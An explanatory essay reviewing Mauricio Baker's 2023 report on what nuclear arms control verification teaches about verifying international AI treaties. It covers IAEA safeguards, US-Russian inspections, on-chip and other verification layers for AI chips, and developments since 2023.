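# Mauricio Baker's 2023 Report on Nuclear Arms Control Verification and AI Treaties

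## What the report asks and how its argument runs

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* examines whether states could verify, or check, each other's compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Baker looks for evidence in nuclear arms control, where states have done most of their verification. He posted the report on the preprint server arXiv on 8 April 2023, when he was at Stanford University. He did the research mainly as an independent contractor with OpenAI's Policy Research Team, and he notes that his views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

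Baker describes a scenario, which he calls optimistic, in which a few countries that lead in AI agree that nobody on their territory may start a high-risk training run without the approval of an independent safety auditor. Each country then needs to know whether the others are keeping the rule. If it cannot find out, it has a reason to cheat before the others do, and little fear of being caught. Baker therefore wants verification to catch violators quickly and reliably, but without exposing so many secrets, or costing so much, that states refuse to accept it. These two demands conflict.

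Other researchers had already drawn on nuclear history for AI policy, but Baker found none who had looked closely at verification, so he set out to do that. Nuclear arms control has more than fifty years of international verification, under more than a dozen agreements that require it. Elsewhere in arms control since the Second World War, he counts only two major agreements that require international verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and presents Baker's as a counterpoint to scepticism about verifying AI agreements.

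### Three families of nuclear treaty

The largest family of treaties is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the central one. It opened for signature in 1968, when five states had recognised nuclear arsenals, and almost every other state joined and promised never to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activity, checks compliance through measures called safeguards. These track uranium and plutonium, because the right kind of either is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Both metals are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track than most things.

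The standard contract between a state and the IAEA is a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares its nuclear facilities to the agency and keeps accounts of the material inside them. Inspectors check the accounts by counting items, weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. They also install cameras and seal stored material so that tampering will show. They visit every month, every three months or every year, depending on the material, so that they can notice a theft before anyone could finish a weapon.

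All this concerns declared facilities. The agreement gives the IAEA few ways to look for undeclared ones, and in the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had used undeclared facilities to come close to building a bomb. The agency responded with a supplement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on more kinds of site, such as uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and, with some qualifications, let inspectors visit nearly any location on their territory. The protocol is voluntary, and many states had still not accepted it by 2023. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University.

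Another group of treaties bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. They limited the missiles, bombers or warheads that each side kept ready for use, and in one case its missile defences. The two states checked each other, without the IAEA. Under the first agreements, in 1972, they relied on national technical means, which are a state's own remote tools such as satellites and radar. The Soviets had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Under most of the treaties from 1987 onwards, each side also told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors visited a fixed quota of declared sites each year to check the data, mostly by counting and measuring. The two states still relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to look for hidden sites. They carried out about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, according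 to Glaser's *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2024).

Test bans, the remaining family of treaties, forbid some or all nuclear explosions. An explosion sends waves through ground, water and air and can release telltale particles, so distant sensors can detect it and analysts can locate it. States used their own sensors to check the early bans. For the comprehensive ban of 1996, an international organisation has been building a network of about 300 sensor stations, which operates although the treaty has never entered into force.

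### From AI in general to chips in particular

Nuclear inspectors mostly measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that independent experts can validate these measurements against objective standards, but that nobody has a comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur. The works that Hatz reviewed add other objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, much of it is software, private firms dominate its development, it changes fast, and governments lack the agreement about its dangers that they had about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Baker grants much of this, noting for example that centrifuges scatter uranium particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and that AI offers no obvious equivalent.

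Baker narrows the problem by considering only the training of models on thousands of highly specialised processors (AI chips). Inspectors can number, count and visit these chips, while algorithms and data are hard to track. One of his two example rules would require developers to stop training a large model if its offensive cyber capabilities reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. He offers it as something states might want to enforce, and takes no position on whether it would be wise.

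Counting chips does not reveal what they have computed, since the same hardware can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Baker therefore turns to on-chip verification, which uses security features in the chips to show what their owners did with them. For the technical details he relies on a companion paper, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which sets out one possible design.

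Shavit's design relies on the fact that a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are split across the memory of many chips. At random times, a chip's firmware saves a copy of the portion on that chip and computes a hash, a short fingerprint unique to that copy. The developer keeps the copy and a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. Later, inspectors draw a random sample of chips from a directory of owners, look for signs of tampering, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript behind each one. They repeat a few segments of the training on a small computing cluster that both sides trust, to check whether the training described in the transcript could have produced the saved weights. If it could, they can use the same cluster to check whether the transcript complies with the rules,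 without seeing the raw data.

An inspector needs to find only one incriminating chip, and a big training run leaves traces on many. For an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. For a run the size of GPT-3, some thirty times smaller, it would take about 24,000 inspections a year. This helps explain why both authors consider only industrial-scale training.

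Shavit describes this as a high-level design with open problems, two of which matter a great deal for Baker. Researchers had already shown how to fake the kind of training record the design borrows from, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or, say, modelling the climate. Baker cites Shavit for what chips could record, and Shavit in turn cites Baker for the claim that inspectors could monitor chip production much as they monitor the production of nuclear fuel.

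### The argument

With the scope narrowed in this way, Baker's reasoning runs as follows.

1. States could require AI chips to carry mechanisms that enable verification, check that the mechanisms are present and intact, and use them to test compliance.
2. The history of nuclear negotiations shows which objections to expect.
3. Three groups of objections matter most for AI: worries about secrecy and security, direct costs, and cultural and legal barriers (the lack of precedents and legal powers for intrusive checks).
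4. With certain preparations, each of these would shrink to a difficulty that was manageable in the nuclear case.
5. So the foreseeable difficulties of verifying such a treaty would mostly be ones that states have overcome before.

In step 3, Baker identifies eleven pressures on nuclear negotiators and sets six aside because they look less serious for AI or because the preparations already deal with them. One of the six is industrial competitiveness, which is an odd choice given the zero-sum competition in AI. Baker suggests that a coalition could protect its competitiveness through joint export controls and technical collaboration. That might work against outsiders, but it doesn't help much if the main competitors are themselves parties to the treaty.

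Step 4 depends on two preparations. First, researchers would have to develop methods for checking chips, given access to them, without exposing private data, creating serious security weaknesses or costing too much. Second, states would have to set up an early, incomplete verification system, with powers flexible enough for them to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. The best nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and Baker wants AI verification to have the chance to improve in the same way. He admits that both preparations are "tall orders".

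Baker's argument depends heavily on the technical preparation. If researchers succeed in building private, secure and cheap checks, most of the secrecy objection disappears, along with much of the cost objection. Baker anticipates the complaint that a study of nuclear politics will miss technical problems peculiar to AI. He replies that those problems are mainly about making verification private and efficient, which the technical preparation already covers. That reply is reasonable, but we can find out whether the preparation will succeed only through engineering, not from the nuclear record.

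The verification technology still needs development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat on-chip features as one of six possible layers of verification, and they expect states to be able to circumvent both these features and separate monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is hopeful about many agreements, even ones needed very soon, but finds that the vast majority of the approaches it covers first need years of research and development. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for verifying a treaty are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that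 the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

### One obstacle at a time

If the research succeeds, whether the conclusion follows still depends on what "manageable" means. Baker says in a footnote that a difficulty is manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or greater difficulty, and the system worked.

Baker shows, at most, that for each obstacle there was a nuclear verification system that coped with it. He does not show that any single system coped with all of them at the levels he has in mind, and a system that could manage each obstacle alone might not manage them all together. His comparisons draw on different systems. For the disclosure of sensitive locations, his most striking precedent is the exchange of data on nuclear weapon bases between Washington and Moscow. For cost, he compares AI inspections with the IAEA's.

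The total matters because states accept or reject a verification system as a whole. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the economics of a pause in AI development agreed by two rival powers. In the model, the pause can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperation. Gan's worked example supports a pause of about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a real pause would last, but burdens that are tolerable individually can still add up to more than a treaty is worth to its parties. Gan's total even leaves out one of Baker's obstacles, the danger that transparency poses to a state's security, because it counts only resources.

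The obstacles are also connected, because some of the secrecy a state gains adds to its costs. In Shavit's design, fingerprints and trusted clusters keep a developer's secrets from the inspector, but saving the weights makes chips pause, and repeating segments of training takes computing power.

Baker could have fixed much of this by relying on a single precedent, IAEA safeguards, which met all three groups of objections at once. States disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, let inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, bore the costs, and accepted wider powers over time. That is a better argument than the patchwork of precedents, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States and China, whose agreement an AI treaty would most need, are both recognised nuclear-weapon states, and such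 states accept safeguards on their commercial plants voluntarily. The treaties that did bind two superpowers to inspect each other covered military hardware at a limited number of sites, with between 10 and 28 inspections a year.

States accepted nuclear inspections after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened their leaders, and less worried governments may not find the same burden manageable. Baker concedes that in 2023 states were probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI because it was a relatively low priority, but he thinks this might change as the risks become more pressing.

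The argument still supports a useful conclusion, though a narrower one than step 5 states. States have revealed the locations of sensitive sites and allowed foreign inspectors near valuable designs, so it is a mistake to dismiss AI verification on the grounds that no state ever would. Baker's argument answers objections of this kind well when each is considered on its own.

Baker does not ask whether an AI treaty would be desirable, given that some rules could have economic or military drawbacks. He also sets aside reasons other than verification that talks might fail, including partisan obstruction, international tension, lobbying against regulation, negotiators who misread each other's red lines, and rapid technological change. Technological change is hard to separate from verification, though. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the weaker side would need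 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start but less than six after two years. Checks that give enough warning early in a treaty may therefore give too little later.

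## How well nuclear verification worked, and how it grew in steps

Baker counts a difficulty as manageable only if the nuclear verification system that faced it worked, which he judges mainly by looking for violations that the verifiers missed. He picks out the strongest widely used system in each family of treaties: comprehensive safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol; the inspections and data exchanges of the INF Treaty, START I (1991) and New START (2010); and the sensor network for the test ban. In 2023 he knew of no major failure in any of these systems, though their weaker predecessors had failed, in some cases badly.

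### What the verifiers caught and missed

Safeguards have worked best at declared facilities. Baker found no case in roughly fifty years of comprehensive safeguards agreements in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material (about enough for one weapon) from a facility under such an agreement. Iraq came closest when, after invading Kuwait, it planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor. It dropped the plan after coalition bombing accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed, so the clean record at declared facilities is partly due to luck.

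The IAEA was much worse at detecting undeclared facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities in pursuit of nuclear weapons while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the agency failed to notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases for a weapons programme in South Korea. All six programmes ended or came to light before they produced a bomb.

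Inspectors did their job in North Korea, but the country still built nuclear weapons. Their first visits showed that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy then failed, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before building the weapons.

When the IAEA investigated secret sites, an intelligence agency had usually told it where to look. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only prompt. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not start any of the four investigations, but almost all of this evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol.

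Inspectors are still useful when the tip comes from a rival's spies, because other governments are more likely to believe inspectors. They can also check a suspect's story. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected reactor. The IAEA took several years after the bombing to conclude that the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor.

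Across the three US-Russian treaties with extensive inspections, Baker finds only one accusation of a serious, secret violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after Russia had begun work on it. Baker still tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. A statement by the US Director of National Intelligence suggests that nobody could have identified the missile as a violation until late in its testing, and the tests continued for about two years after the accusation. By 2019, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range arsenal before the treaty.

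The INF inspections ended in 2001, according to Glaser, years before Russia began developing the missile. The case is therefore evidence about satellites and intelligence work, with very little bearing on inspectors.

The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. North Korea also announced them, which confirms the detections but made them fairly easy to make. The most serious suspected secret test that Baker discusses, the Vela incident of 1979, predates the network, and the evidence on whether it was a nuclear test is mixed.

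### How much the record proves

Baker acknowledges that few states have tried to cheat, which makes the absence of known failures less impressive. Nobody has credibly accused Washington or Moscow of keeping long-range weapons far above the agreed limits, so the treaties' ability to catch the most serious violation remains untested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. The IAEA used its wider powers under the protocol to take samples at three suspect locations, and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Baker counts this as a success, but notes that nobody had established how long the agency took to discover the activities. Any delay matters because verification is meant to give warning.

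Few states have tried to cheat under the Additional Protocol. The protocol may deter them, or the states that accept it may mostly be ones that never wanted a bomb, since it is voluntary and a state with something to hide has good reason to refuse. The record isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The agency is also slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The backlog was similar for 2019, at 62 of 131 states, so the pandemic does not explain it. The agency could not yet rule out secret activities in nearly half the states under its strongest system, though it was not accusing those states of any.

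Nuclear programs that stayed secret would not appear in the historical record, but Baker thinks there are probably few of them. States that want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige have to let others know they have them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. This reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because a government that secretly trained a forbidden model could benefit from using it without saying how it was made.

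### Detection and political collapse since 2023

The two largest setbacks since Baker wrote concern access to sites. In neither did a cheat first have to outwit the inspectors.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the pandemic and never resumed them. Washington had certified Russian compliance every year until then. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in violation for refusing to let inspectors return, and Russia suspended its participation the following month. The treaty expired in 2026 with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). That report, partly a history of verification, was co-written by a former Soviet and Russian negotiator and the principal author of the Additional Protocol's template. It attributes the end of the INF Treaty in 2019 partly to the two sides' failure to make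 full use of the treaty's commission for resolving disputes, and argues that positions harden once such disputes become public.

Iran is the more serious case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran had still not let inspectors return to them by 19 November 2026. Iran had also not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the previous quarter the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Four Western governments complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. Without an unbroken record from seals and cameras, the agency can't rely on its old count to know where the material is, so inspectors have to find and measure it again.

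Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the agency has also never seen that plant. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran's nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran says normal safeguards are "materially impracticable" under continuous attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from its state broadcaster, Press TV. IAEA head Rafael Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The four Western governments say no technical obstacle remains.

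In both cases verification collapsed for political reasons, although in Iran detection soon became a problem too. Baker's measure of success covers violations that verifiers might have missed while the system was running, but not the risk that a government will shut the system down. An AI treaty would also face that risk. START I even allowed either side to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis.

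### Why the strong systems started weak

The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they expanded toward covering all of a state's declared nuclear facilities, and in the 1990s they came to cover undeclared ones in many states as well. According to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would at first have regarded short-notice and unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

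The superpowers also expanded verification in steps. They first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but, as Mayhew and colleagues describe, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban they could check from a distance. The 1972 agreements also involved no inspectors. The INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START I extended them to long-range missiles under a 74-page protocol.

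Progress was uneven. A 2002 treaty on strategic weapons had no verification measures of its own and relied on START I's. New START then reduced START I's twelve types of inspection to two, largely to save money.

The IAEA's weakness on undeclared facilities also dates from an early compromise. Experts give four reasons why the negotiators of comprehensive safeguards left the gap:

- they expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them;
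- they thought most states would find it too hard to build a complete nuclear fuel supply of their own;
- they considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable; and
- they knew of no good method for the agency to find hidden sites.

Baker warns that the experts offer little evidence for these explanations. If the experts are right, the first assumption was wrong, as Iraq later showed, and the others became less true over time. The agreements allowed "special inspections" of suspect places, but in practice the agency needed credible evidence of a violation before it could request one. The agency did not conduct one in Syria even after Israel bombed the suspected reactor.

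Inspectors learned only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war that part of its bomb programme had been in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. Grossi later said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards".

Some of the reforms that followed came faster than others. The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand design information earlier, so it began to do both. Broader access to undeclared sites required the Additional Protocol. The agency's board approved the protocol's template only in 1997, and each state then had to accept it separately. Baker therefore wants an AI verification body to have flexible authority from the start, so that it could strengthen its methods without going back to every national legislature.

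This is good advice, but it partly conflicts with Baker's advice to start small. States accept a modest system partly because it is modest, so they have a reason to resist it from the start if they can see that its powers may later expand without their consent. Negotiators of the early safeguards had the opposite worry, that flexibility could be used to weaken the system, and Baker concedes that this was reasonable.

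In the 1990s, after a shock, states let the IAEA use authority that they had already granted it in signed agreements but that it had not been using. This suggests that an AI treaty could allow its inspectorate to adopt new measuring techniques by majority vote, while leaving access to new kinds of site for later negotiation. Such a provision would not have closed the gap in Iraq's case, but fewer changes would have needed ratification.

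### Danger, politics and speed

As Hatz noted, critics object that people agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. The objection is fair, but it overstates Hiroshima's effect, because international inspectors still had no working set of rules fifteen years later. The United Nations set up a commission in 1946 to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The commission debated where inspectors could go until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and then stopped functioning. The IAEA did not have its first safeguards system until 1961.

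One of the studies Hatz reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading, which suggests that fear of the weapon was not enough. The study considers a similar basis for an AI agreement unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean, a more demanding condition than a frightening accident.

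*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, supports this with a comparison of 31 arms control agreements. It scores each agreement out of 100 for the intensity of its verification, based on factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. The treaty banning biological weapons scored only 19, while Open Skies, which lets states fly surveillance aircraft over one another, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The highest scores went to START I (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49).

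The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its authors chose the weights, so small differences in score mean little. It also measures how intensive verification was on paper, not how well it worked or how long it lasted, and none of the four top-scoring agreements still operates.

Nuclear verification is a mixed precedent for the AI treaties Baker considers. Bilateral treaties did well because each side had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other, which might also be true of an agreement between the United States and China. Verification was weaker for equally dangerous weapons when many states had to agree. A worldwide AI treaty would probably also need a different kind of inspector than a bilateral one. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33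 treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution in nearly half.

Keeping up with the speed of AI development is the harder problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspection rules of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty largely still hold because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. Six years passed between the exposure of Iraq's nuclear program and the approval of the Additional Protocol's template, which states then still had to ratify. By their figures, AI would go through three to twelve cycles in those six years. Even nuclear verification has struggled to keep up with technology. Baker notes critics who say that the IAEA's inspection intervals are out of date, because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster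 than the equipment in use when the agency set them.

Baker's best reply is that much of the delay had legal causes, and that flexible authority could remove some of it. To remove some of the politics as well, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. At present a state has to make the accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have tended not to when the suspect has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would help if governments accepted them in advance and still admitted inspectors when an inspection was triggered. Iran shows how important it is that governments actually admit the inspectors.

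Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a slower route to an international AI agency, in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then share data and methods with one another. Governments would agree common safeguards at summits and begin to monitor compliance by comparing what companies publish with what regulators require, and by trying out remote cryptographic checks. Trial inspections of data centres would come last, to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

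This resembles the limited early system that Baker wants, and Belfield expects it to grow as IAEA safeguards did. He also accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build, which is hard to reconcile with cycles of six to 24 months. The order of the phases makes this worse. Governments resisted physical access longest in the nuclear case, and the IAEA started on it early, at research reactors where relatively little was at stake. Trial visits to a few unremarkable data centres could begin well before governments agree on what inspectors will eventually enforce.

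## How states protected secrets during inspections, and whether AI developers could

Governments resisted physical access for so long in large part because they feared spying. The Soviet Union refused inspections under the 1972 agreements for this reason. A historian Baker quotes writes that states also feared industrial espionage by IAEA inspectors, and still do. Countries with world-leading industries seem to have worried most. Japan, for example, pushed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose.

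These governments eventually let inspectors in, even near centrifuges and missiles. Politics had changed by then, but negotiators had also worked out precautions that limited what the inspectors could learn.

### Counting warheads without studying them

Under START I, the host country's officials checked the inspectors' equipment and provided some of it. They also controlled the inspectors' travel and escorted them throughout the visit, but could not interfere with the inspection. To detect sabotage by the hosts, inspectors could test the instruments against calibration standards. In some inspections, they could also patrol the perimeter and search departing vehicles in case the hosts tried to smuggle out banned items.

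Foreign monitors lived and worked near three missile assembly sites and watched the fences, but never went inside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates, with advance notice, and the monitors measured it there or, when necessary, X-rayed it. They could learn whether banned missiles were leaving, but very little about how the plant made the permitted ones. The IAEA does put cameras inside nuclear plants, but they do not transmit live pictures.

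New START limited the total number of warheads, and a missile can carry several, so inspectors had to count the warheads on particular missiles. Host crews opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over what was inside, so that inspectors could count the objects without seeing their technical characteristics.

The precautions seem to have worked. The IAEA reported in 1998 that in nearly three decades nobody had substantiated a leak of safeguards information, and no government under safeguards had complained of one. However, the agency was describing its own conduct, and a government that lost a secret might have kept quiet about it.

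Baker relies on treaty texts, negotiating histories and the recollections of Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START. He found no detailed public sources on the informal talks about how inspections would work, and he says he probably misses important parts of the politics. His sources are good evidence of what the precautions were, but weaker evidence of how much they mattered when governments decided to accept inspections.

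### Three things an AI developer would have to accept

Baker expects AI developers and their governments to object to disclosing where their chips are, letting inspectors near them, and building verification features into them.

Washington and Moscow exchanged data on the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, even though those bases would have been obvious targets in a war. This is a close precedent for disclosing the locations of data centres, and it is hard to argue that those are more dangerous to share.

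Nuclear inspections are also a good precedent for letting inspectors near the chips. An inspector can read a chip's serial number without learning anything about the model it is training, much as a nuclear inspector could stand near a centrifuge without taking it apart. Some owners will see any foreigner in the building as a risk, even if they can't say what the risk is. States accepted inspectors at nuclear sites despite the same worry.

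The nuclear evidence adds almost nothing to the case for verification features built into AI chips. START I required each type of missile to have distinguishing characteristics so that inspectors could tell the types apart. But these characteristics do not record what a missile's owner does with it, and a verification feature in an AI chip would have to do something like that. For such features, Baker relies on the technical preparation he proposes, which is the development of private and secure checks.

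### When the evidence is itself the secret

The soft cover worked because inspectors only had to count warheads, which they could do without seeing the design. Some AI rules also depend on a number, such as a limit on the computation used in a training run. Baker's two example rules would require closer inspection. One forbids models from reaching a certain level of cyber capability, so someone would have to test the model. The other would require developers to use certain safety measures when training models for autonomous weapons, so someone would have to examine how a rival's military trained its systems.

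A rival would like to steal the model, the data and the code. These are also easier to steal than a weapon, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model, while one who gets a good look at a warhead still has to build it.

Baker concedes in an appendix that nuclear inspectors never had to catch a violation by examining software, AI hardware or models, so nuclear practice offers "no obvious analogues". He adds that inspectors verified nuclear treaties without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, and that it is unclear whether AI verification could protect intellectual property equally well. These caveats belonged in the main argument, because they leave his claim about secrecy well supported for the buildings and the chips but poorly supported for what the chips compute.

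The nearest nuclear parallel is probably telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. START I required the two sides to exchange it and banned them from encrypting it or sealing it in capsules, with 11 exceptions a year. The rivals therefore shared performance data on their most important weapons, but receiving that data didn't give either side the other's missiles.

### Six layers instead of one

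Baker and colleagues took up this problem directly in 2025. They reviewed research on machine learning, computer security, international relations and arms control, and looked for ways to defeat each verification method they found. They also interviewed 18 experts, mainly to catch errors and omissions in their findings. Starting from a framework that the IAEA uses, they concluded that a verifier has to establish four things:

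- the developer really did the computing that it declared;
- that computing followed the rules;
- the developer's known data centres did no other large-scale computing; and
- the developer has no large hidden clusters of chips.

They then describe six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, establish all four points without the others:

1. security features built into AI chips, which can certify what the chips did;
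2. network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with what the developer declared;
3. sensors that measure things like power use from outside the chips, combined with re-running samples of the declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff; and
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

Two technologies could let a verifier test a model without taking a copy of it. One is confidential computing, a security feature of some chips. The developer supplies its model encrypted, and the verifier supplies encrypted test questions. Both sides can read the program that will run the model on the questions before they agree to it. The chip then decrypts the data only for that program and signs the result to prove which program produced it. The verifier might receive only "pass" or "fail", which leaves almost no room to smuggle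 out a model. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't prepare the model for them.

The other is a small trusted cluster, which Shavit's design also uses. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the room around them, limits what the machines can transmit, blocks stray electromagnetic signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Foreign monitors once watched a missile plant's gate for departing missiles, and here the host does the same for secrets. Nuclear practice is more useful here than Baker's 2023 appendix implies, because states already know how to guard a site physically.

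The largest change from 2023 concerns on-chip verification, which was then Baker's only approach. He and his co-authors later judged that it faced "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". Security features on other high-performance chips have a mixed record at best. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Chip companies have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and they seldom ask leading outside experts to attack their products. In a treaty between rivals, the verifier may also distrust the chip's maker, and the other side controls the building that houses the chip.

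Owners usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Proving that a new design is sound might also require its makers to disclose much of it, so a state that protects its AI companies' secrets this way could expose those of its chip companies.

Taps and sensors avoid the worst of this problem because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing chips. But they monitor the chips' behaviour from outside, which makes them less precise, and a complete system might need millions of them. Each side would also have to make sure that the devices were not being used to spy on it.

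The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Inspectors can agree in advance to ask staff only narrow questions, which protects most technical secrets. Large AI projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Nobody knows how well these layers would work against a small, carefully vetted team, and the number of witnesses will fall as AI takes over more of the work.

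Six layers of verification are much better than one, since a cheat would have to get past all of them. Baker and his co-authors also found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, though engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology.

### Replacing technology with access

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that when verification technology is not ready, giving inspectors more physical access can often substitute for it. One of their proposals is to restrict the cables so that a group of, say, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not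 read any code.

This is the best equivalent of the soft cover suggested for AI, because the check is physically separate from the secret. It would need updating, though. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training models across scattered groups of chips, which would make a slow link less of an obstacle.

Access helps much less when a rule concerns what a model can do. Without some way to test the model, an inspector could spend a month in a data centre and learn nothing about its cyber capabilities. Scher and Thiergart suggest confidential computing for such tests, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes, however, that states could verify rules on AI in data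 centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would partly involve building a data centre that both sides had checked and that could run private computations. Both reports support building a shared facility, but they differ on how hard that would be.

More access also brings back the original objection. If the technology is late, sending more inspectors instead will not reassure a government that fears spies.

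### What a clean report gives away

A verifier can learn useful information even if no model or code leaks. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor might want to know how many chips each side has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Even summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments if an analyst combined them with satellite images, hiring and publications. The other side can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what the data might reveal then.

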